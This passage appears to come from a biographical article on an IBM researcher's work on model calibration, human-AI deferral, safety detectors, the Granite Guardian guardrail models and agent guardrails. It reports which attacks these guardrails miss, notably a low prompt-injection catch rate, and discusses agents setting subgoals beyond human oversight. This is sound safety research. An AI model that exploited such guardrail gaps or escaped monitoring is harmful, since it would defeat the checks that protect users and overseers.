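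To find the best temperature, one normally needs questions with known answers from the task at hand. For a new task there may be none. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small auxiliary network to predict the temperature from the questions alone. Sattigeri is fourth of the six authors. The method works as follows:

1. Collect several tasks with known answers.
2. For each question, take the language model's internal representation and let the auxiliary network turn it into a temperature.
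3. Average these temperatures over the questions of a task.
4. Adjust the auxiliary network so that, at the average temperature, the language model gives the correct answers as much probability as possible. A mild penalty keeps the temperatures from becoming extreme.
5. For a new task, run the auxiliary network on the unlabelled questions and use the average.

The language model itself never changes, and answering takes only about 0.5% longer. Averaging worked slightly better than giving each question its own temperature.

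The researchers measured success by expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighting each group by its number of answers. For example, if half the answers have 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

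The main tests used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench supplied 23 varied multiple-choice tasks. For each task in these two collections, the team trained Thermometer on all the others. For MRQA, which has questions with free-form answers, the team asked the language model whether its own answer was correct, and Thermometer adjusted the model's confidence in "yes" or "no".

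| Method | Error, MMLU | Error, BIG-bench | Error, MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.127 |
| Asking the model to state its confidence | 0.315 | 0.225 | 0.130 |
| One temperature tuned on the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature tuned on the task's own answers | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

On MMLU, Thermometer reduced the error in all 57 subjects and nearly matched the last row, which uses answers that Thermometer isn't given. But a single temperature borrowed from other tasks did as well on BIG-bench and almost as well on MRQA, so predicting a separate temperature for each task helped little there. With another model, FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer was clearly better on BIG-bench, with an error of 0.078 against 0.121.

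Temperatures that Thermometer predicted with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Ordinary temperature scaling needed about 30 labelled examples from a new task to match Thermometer. But Thermometer needs a good supply of other tasks to train on. Its performance improved sharply between five and ten training tasks and more slowly after that. It also cannot pick out wrong answers, because a higher temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

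These results cover models from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers left larger models, summaries and translation for later work. Thermometer also needs a model's raw scores and internal representations, which companies often keep private. dblp lists two follow-ups by Sattigeri and other colleagues. A 2024 conference paper measures uncertainty in long answers, and a 2025 journal article estimates confidence with only "black-box access" to the model. Granite Guardian also indicates confidence by attaching a probability to each risk it reports.

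### Deciding who should decide

A calibrated model can signal uncertainty, but someone still has to decide what to do next. One option is to show a person the model's answer as a second opinion. People tend to rely on such advice even when it is wrong, and the pair rarely does better than the stronger of the two alone. In the project with Sontag, the team studied an alternative in which either the model or the person decides each case.

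Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train two things together: a classifier m, which makes predictions, and a rejector r, which sends each case to the classifier (r = 0) or to the human (r = 1). The aim is to minimise the error rate of the team:

P[(1 − r(X)) m(X) + r(X) h(Z) ≠ Y]

X is the classifier's input, such as an X-ray, and Y is the true label. The human's prediction h may depend on other information Z, such as a conversation with the patient.

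Training the two together matters because the classifier that is most accurate on its own may not give the best results when paired with a person. Suppose 60 of 100 X-rays are routine and 40 are unusual, and a radiologist reads 90% of the unusual ones correctly. One classifier is right on 80% of each kind. Another is right on 95% of the routine ones but only 50% of the unusual ones. Alone, the first classifier is better, with 80 correct against 77. If the radiologist reads the unusual ones instead, the total is 84 correct with the first classifier and 93 with the second.

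Finding the best pair of classifier and rejector is hard even when each separates cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The paper proves that even when a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find a pair with an error noticeably below 50%. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems differ, as most computer scientists believe.

Their exact algorithm therefore accepts that the search may be slow. For each training case, let t be 1 if the classifier is wrong and e be 1 if the human is wrong. The team's error on that case is

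(1 − r) × t + r × e

The product of r and t makes the problem difficult for standard software. Since both are either 0 or 1, (1 − r) × t equals the larger of 0 and t − r. Substituting this turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers handle well up to a moderate size. The program has two yes-or-no variables for every training case. Users can add conditions, such as a limit on how many cases go to the human or equal error rates across groups.

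For larger datasets, the paper offers an approximate training loss that does not penalise the classifier for failing on a case the human gets right, so training can focus on the other cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) had proposed a loss with a theoretical guarantee in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, but the guarantee holds only if training can choose among all possible functions, not just straight lines.

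On 1,000 artificial cases with some noise, the best possible test error was about 7.5%. The exact algorithm had an error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the 2020 method, the best of the older ones, 21.4%. The exact algorithm minimizes error on the training data, so it can still miss the optimum on new cases. In a second test, a simulated expert labeled some classes of CIFAR-10 pictures perfectly and guessed on the rest. The new loss beat the next-best method by 0.8 percentage points on average.

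The team also used five real datasets, including chest X-rays and posts that people had labelled for hate speech. On these, the new loss was competitive with the best older methods but not clearly ahead, and the human and classifier together were often more accurate than either alone. The human decisions came from existing records, so the tests do not show how people behave when a system gives them only the cases that are hard for it.

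The method also treats the human as a fixed predictor, although people tire and learn. Researchers have since worked on this problem, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which cites the 2023 paper.

### Teaching people when to rely on AI

In many jobs the person keeps the final say, so the alternative is to teach people when to trust the AI. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a short training stage for this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people have relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, refining the description by contrasting cases inside the group with cases outside it. People learn the resulting rules before they start. One rule might be to check the AI's answer whenever a picture is dark.

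The authors tested the training with people on two tasks, finding objects in images and answering questions, and report that it can make human-AI teams more accurate. These studies measured what people did when working with an AI, which the deferral experiments did not.

The collaboration then turned to programming. *The RealHumanEval*, which first appeared in 2024 and came out in a journal in 2025, evaluates language models by how well they support programmers. Its name recalls HumanEval, a widely used test from 2021 in which models write short programs on their own. Mozannar is first of the ten authors, Sattigeri eighth and Sontag last. Sattigeri also gave a talk on reliable AI-assisted decision-making at the National Academy of Sciences in 2024.

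## Safeguards for language models and his present role, 2024 to 2026

Companies often use language models that they cannot retrain, so they need another way to catch harmful or unreliable text. IBM Research began with small classifiers that it calls detectors, each for one type of problem, such as explicit hate, implicit hate or an answer that strays from its source. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection. A detector can have as few as 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while a language model has billions. The paper lists its 38 authors alphabetically but names two corresponding authors, Sattigeri and his IBM colleague Manish Nagireddy.

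IBM put three detectors into an internal laboratory for trying out prompts, which had more than 25,000 users. The team found that the implicit hate detector often flagged harmless text, and with too much confidence. They tried conformal prediction, which gives each text one label or, in doubtful cases, both "hate" and "not hate". When the detector abstained on the doubtful texts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 3% on the rest.

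*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), with Sattigeri as last of four authors, traced similar false alarms in a social bias detector to its confusion between using a prejudice and mentioning one. "Immigrants are lazy" uses a prejudice, while "It is wrong to call immigrants lazy" mentions it to reject it. The team had a language model write more than 300,000 contrasting examples and trained a new detector, the same size as the old one, on them. In the cascade, the new detector checks only text that the old one has flagged. The main test used about 10,400 texts, half hate speech and half replies to it.

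| Detector | Harmless text flagged | Biased text missed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 82.4% | 5.0% | 110 million |
| New detector alone | 36.6% | 4.1% | 110 million |
| Cascade of both | 32.7% | 8.3% | 2 × 110 million |
| Llama Guard, from Meta | 9.3% | 5.4% | 7 billion |

Most of the improvement came from the new examples. The cascade lowered the false-positive rate by another four points but doubled the share of missed bias. Llama Guard produced far fewer false positives, but it is more than 30 times the cascade's size.

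A company can also train the language model itself to follow company rules. Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Studio*, propose a system in which "Framers" turn a policy document into training examples, "Instructors" train the model on them and "Auditors" test the result. They tried it on IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines. The 19 authors, again listed alphabetically, argue that no general list of harms suits every organisation. For example, a medical chatbot shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a grocery shop may want its chatbot never to mention poisonous foods.

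### Granite Guardian

In December 2024, IBM researchers combined many of these checks in one family of guardrail models. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes two open-source versions, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Sattigeri is the last of the paper's 23 authors and, like Varshney, one of its four corresponding authors. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the project's lead researcher. The paper marks five other authors as equal contributors but does not describe who did what.

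The models detect these risks:

- **Harmful content:** social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour, plus a general category of harm.
- **Jailbreaking:** prompts that try to get around a language model's safeguards.
- **Unreliable answers from documents:** retrieved documents that don't fit the question, responses that don't answer it, and responses that lack groundedness, meaning that the documents do not support them.

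The paper illustrates groundedness with a text about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, which Jonas Mekas first showed on 16 July 1964. A faulty response dates the showing to 24 December 1922, Mekas's date of birth. That date appears in the text, so a search for matching words would not expose the error.

People labelled part of the training data. The team created 7,000 pairs by combining prompts from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic with responses from three language models. Three people independently labelled each pair, judging whether the prompt and the response were safe and which type of risk they contained. The team then used an early version of Granite Guardian to find the 1,000 additional examples on which it was least certain, and had people label those too. The authors describe the annotators as diverse in age, education and ethnicity, but all 18 in the paper's table were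 from the United States, and people elsewhere may judge offensive language differently.

Language models wrote further examples, including adversarial prompts, wrong answers about documents, and harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

Each example fills in a template with four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's.
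2. The text to judge.
3. A definition of the risk.
4. A request to answer "Yes" or "No".

The definition is part of the input, so a company can write its own without retraining the model. This meets the same need for local rules as Alignment Studio. The paper warns that users must test such definitions.

To build the guardrail, the team fine-tuned IBM's Granite 3.0 language models, training them further on completed templates with the correct "Yes" or "No" as the target. Models that had already learned to follow instructions worked better than those that had not. The team suspects that these models had learned to separate acceptable from unacceptable text during earlier safety training.

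### From "Yes" and "No" to a score

A bare "Yes" doesn't show how sure the model is, so Granite Guardian also reports a probability of risk. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The score comes from these probabilities:

1. Take the 20 most probable tokens for the start of the answer.
2. Add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes", whatever their capitals or spacing, and do the same for "no".
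3. Divide the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals.

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "yes" 0.15, while "No" has 0.25 and "no" 0.05. The totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.1, which belongs to other tokens.

Users can set their own threshold for this score, as the Arizona State team did for its ion-channel detector. The calculation does not guarantee calibration, so the score may need a correction like Thermometer's.

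### The results of December 2024

The team used a combination of public datasets to test how well the models detect harm. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Recall and precision depend on a threshold, which was 0.5 in these tests.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
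|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 0.871 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 0.782 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion | 0.841 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The larger Granite Guardian caught more of the harmful cases than its rivals, but a larger share of the cases it flagged were harmless. The comparison also somewhat favoured it. The team ran ShieldGemma, a Google model, only with its policy on "dangerous content", although the datasets cover other harms too. Three of the datasets draw prompts from the same Anthropic collection as Granite Guardian's training data. Granite Guardian had the best F1 score on those three and on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries. On the other four datasets in the paper's breakdown, at least one Llama Guard model scored higher.

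At a false-positive rate of 10%, the larger model caught about 68% of harmful cases. Roughly 40% of the test examples were harmful, far more than most companies would see. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the same rates would produce 68 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 6% of alarms would be correct. A company with mostly harmless traffic would need a stricter threshold.

For groundedness, the larger Granite Guardian model had an average AUC of 0.854 over nine datasets, second to MiniCheck, a specialist model that scored 0.873. WeCheck, another specialist, scored 0.850 with only 0.4 billion parameters. A company that needs only this check could therefore get nearly the same result from a model a twentieth of the size, so Granite Guardian's advantage is the range of checks it performs.

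### Later versions and a rival's test

A version of the paper appeared in the industry track of NAACL, a language processing conference, in 2025. For that year, Sattigeri's CV lists first place for Granite Guardian on GuardBench, with 86% accuracy across 40 datasets. It also lists first place on the REVEAL benchmark and third on LLM-AggreFact, which tests groundedness. The entries do not give the model's version, and accuracy alone does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

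By July 2026 the series had reached at least version 3.3. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) compared that version's 8-billion-parameter model with Addagada's own competing classifier, which has 184 million parameters.

| Test | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Semalith 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, HarmBench | 100% | 85.3% |
| Harmful requests caught, HEx-PHI | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| Prompt injections caught, HackaPrompt | 17.8% | 99.4% |
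| Harmless requests to agents flagged | 0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless BeaverTails entries flagged | 54.9% | 47.4% |

Granite Guardian also had the highest F1 score on ToxicChat, 0.691. The paper gives two different figures for Semalith 1.3 on this benchmark, 0.220 and 0.624, both lower. Granite Guardian did badly on prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a system's instructions. The 2024 paper does not list these as a separate risk, so the jailbreaking check may not cover them.

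Addagada treats the 54.9% as a warning for banks and describes the 532 BeaverTails entries as financial content, which is doubtful because BeaverTails covers subjects such as animal abuse, hate speech and privacy. It pairs provocative questions with responses, so a guardrail that reacts to the question will flag many safe responses. This may explain why Semalith did poorly too. Still, the model that flagged 54.9% of these entries flagged none of 208 harmless requests to agents, so a company has to measure false alarms on its own kind of text.

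### Why no guardrail can promise perfection

Better training can reduce these errors, but for some rules it can never remove them all. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and lets every permitted one through. If a language model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule.

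The proof turns a perfect guard into an algorithm that decides whether any given text breaks the rule. The algorithm runs the language model on one prompt after another, with different random choices, until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. The text breaks the rule if and only if the guard blocks it. But for some rules, mathematicians have shown that no such algorithm can exist. One example is a ban on programs that would ever delete a file, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. For such a rule, any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

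An exact guard is possible for simpler rules, such as a list of banned phrases, and for outputs of limited length. Real systems do limit length, but a guard that is possible in theory may still be impractical to build. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a guardrail can still be accurate enough to be useful. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies specify which errors they tolerate, how often and under what conditions.

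None of this contradicts the Granite Guardian paper. Padhi and colleagues rank their model above its rivals, calling it the "most generalizable and competitive" one available, but they do not promise that it will catch everything. They say that they trained and tested it only on English, that attacks may still produce unsafe results, and that the same text can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. They also acknowledge that labels for subtle cases are subjective. The earlier detectors paper went further, arguing that what counts as stigma depends on the values of a particular social group.

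### Agents

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending email. Sattigeri is tenth of 14 IBM authors on *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). They argue that developers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate both what groups of agents can do and the risks those groups create.

Their argument depends on a definition of agency with three conditions. A system must act towards a goal, represent how its actions affect outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Several simple agents together may meet all three better than any one of them alone.

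This can become risky when agents set subgoals. If one agent splits up a task and gives part of it to another, the two have set a goal that no person chose. The longer the chain of handovers, the less the original human instruction limits what happens at the end. People cannot check every subgoal as fast as agents work, and an agent that did the checking would itself need monitoring.

The authors suggest dividing decisions between agents and people in advance. Agents would keep urgent and routine ones, while people would keep long-term choices, value judgements and anything with serious or irreversible risks. An uncertain agent would hand the decision to a person, much as in Sattigeri's work with Sontag. The authors admit that many small, low-risk decisions could add up to a large one, and they leave open how to detect this. They argue for studying whole systems by drawing comparisons with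 child development, the brain and human groups. The paper contains no experiments and doesn't show how often agents produce these effects.

A more practical project checks an agent's plan before it acts. Sattigeri is thirteenth of 14 authors of Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, a collaboration between IBM and several universities. The conference abstract argues that it is often safest to step in at the planning stage, since some harm is severe once an action has happened. Examples of risky plans are scarce, so the team built a generator called AuraGen. *DRAFT*, a later paper by other researchers, describes its steps, *DRAFT* (2026) being one of the works that discuss such training data:

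1. Write a harmless sequence of steps for a task.
2. Insert a risk of a chosen type and difficulty.
3. Use another model to score the results and discard poor ones.

A harmless plan might be to find a flight, book it and email the receipt to the traveller. The risky version might also send the traveller's passport details to a stranger. Because the team uses the generator to insert each risk, they know the correct label and can test a guardrail on each type separately. The weakness is that invented risks may differ from those agents face in practice.

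Checking plans also cannot catch a danger that arises only while the agent is working. Amer and colleagues favour controls that act during that work. They show that a monitor that sees and can stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on particular actions, even where no guard could assess a program's text beforehand. The two approaches could be used together, with a plan check to catch problems early and a monitor to block forbidden actions.

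### Present position

Sattigeri's CV gives his title as Principal Research Scientist at IBM and the MIT-IBM lab for the whole period since December 2015. That cannot be exact, because the lab was founded in 2017. The lab's undated profile of him gives his title as Research Staff Member. The profile lists papers from 2023 but describes his current work as generative models and data-efficient algorithms, which fits earlier years better. The date of his promotion is therefore unclear.

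According to his CV, his job is to research efficient, robust, interpretable and trustworthy AI, build tools for business problems, and produce publications and patents. Besides Granite Guardian, he leads research on calibration and uncertainty in large models. He also continues to work on explanation, and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers, lists him as a co-author of a 2025 paper on a method that scores how much each part of a source text influenced a model's response. In 2024 he spoke at a NAACL workshop on the governance and alignment of language models, and at an MIT conference on AI ethics. The CV also lists him as an associate editor of two journals, *Digital Signal Processing* and *Pattern Recognition*.

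The agent paper listed his affiliations as IBM Research and the MIT-IBM lab in October 2025. Huang and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. His CV has no entries after 2025, so it does not show whether his post changed later.
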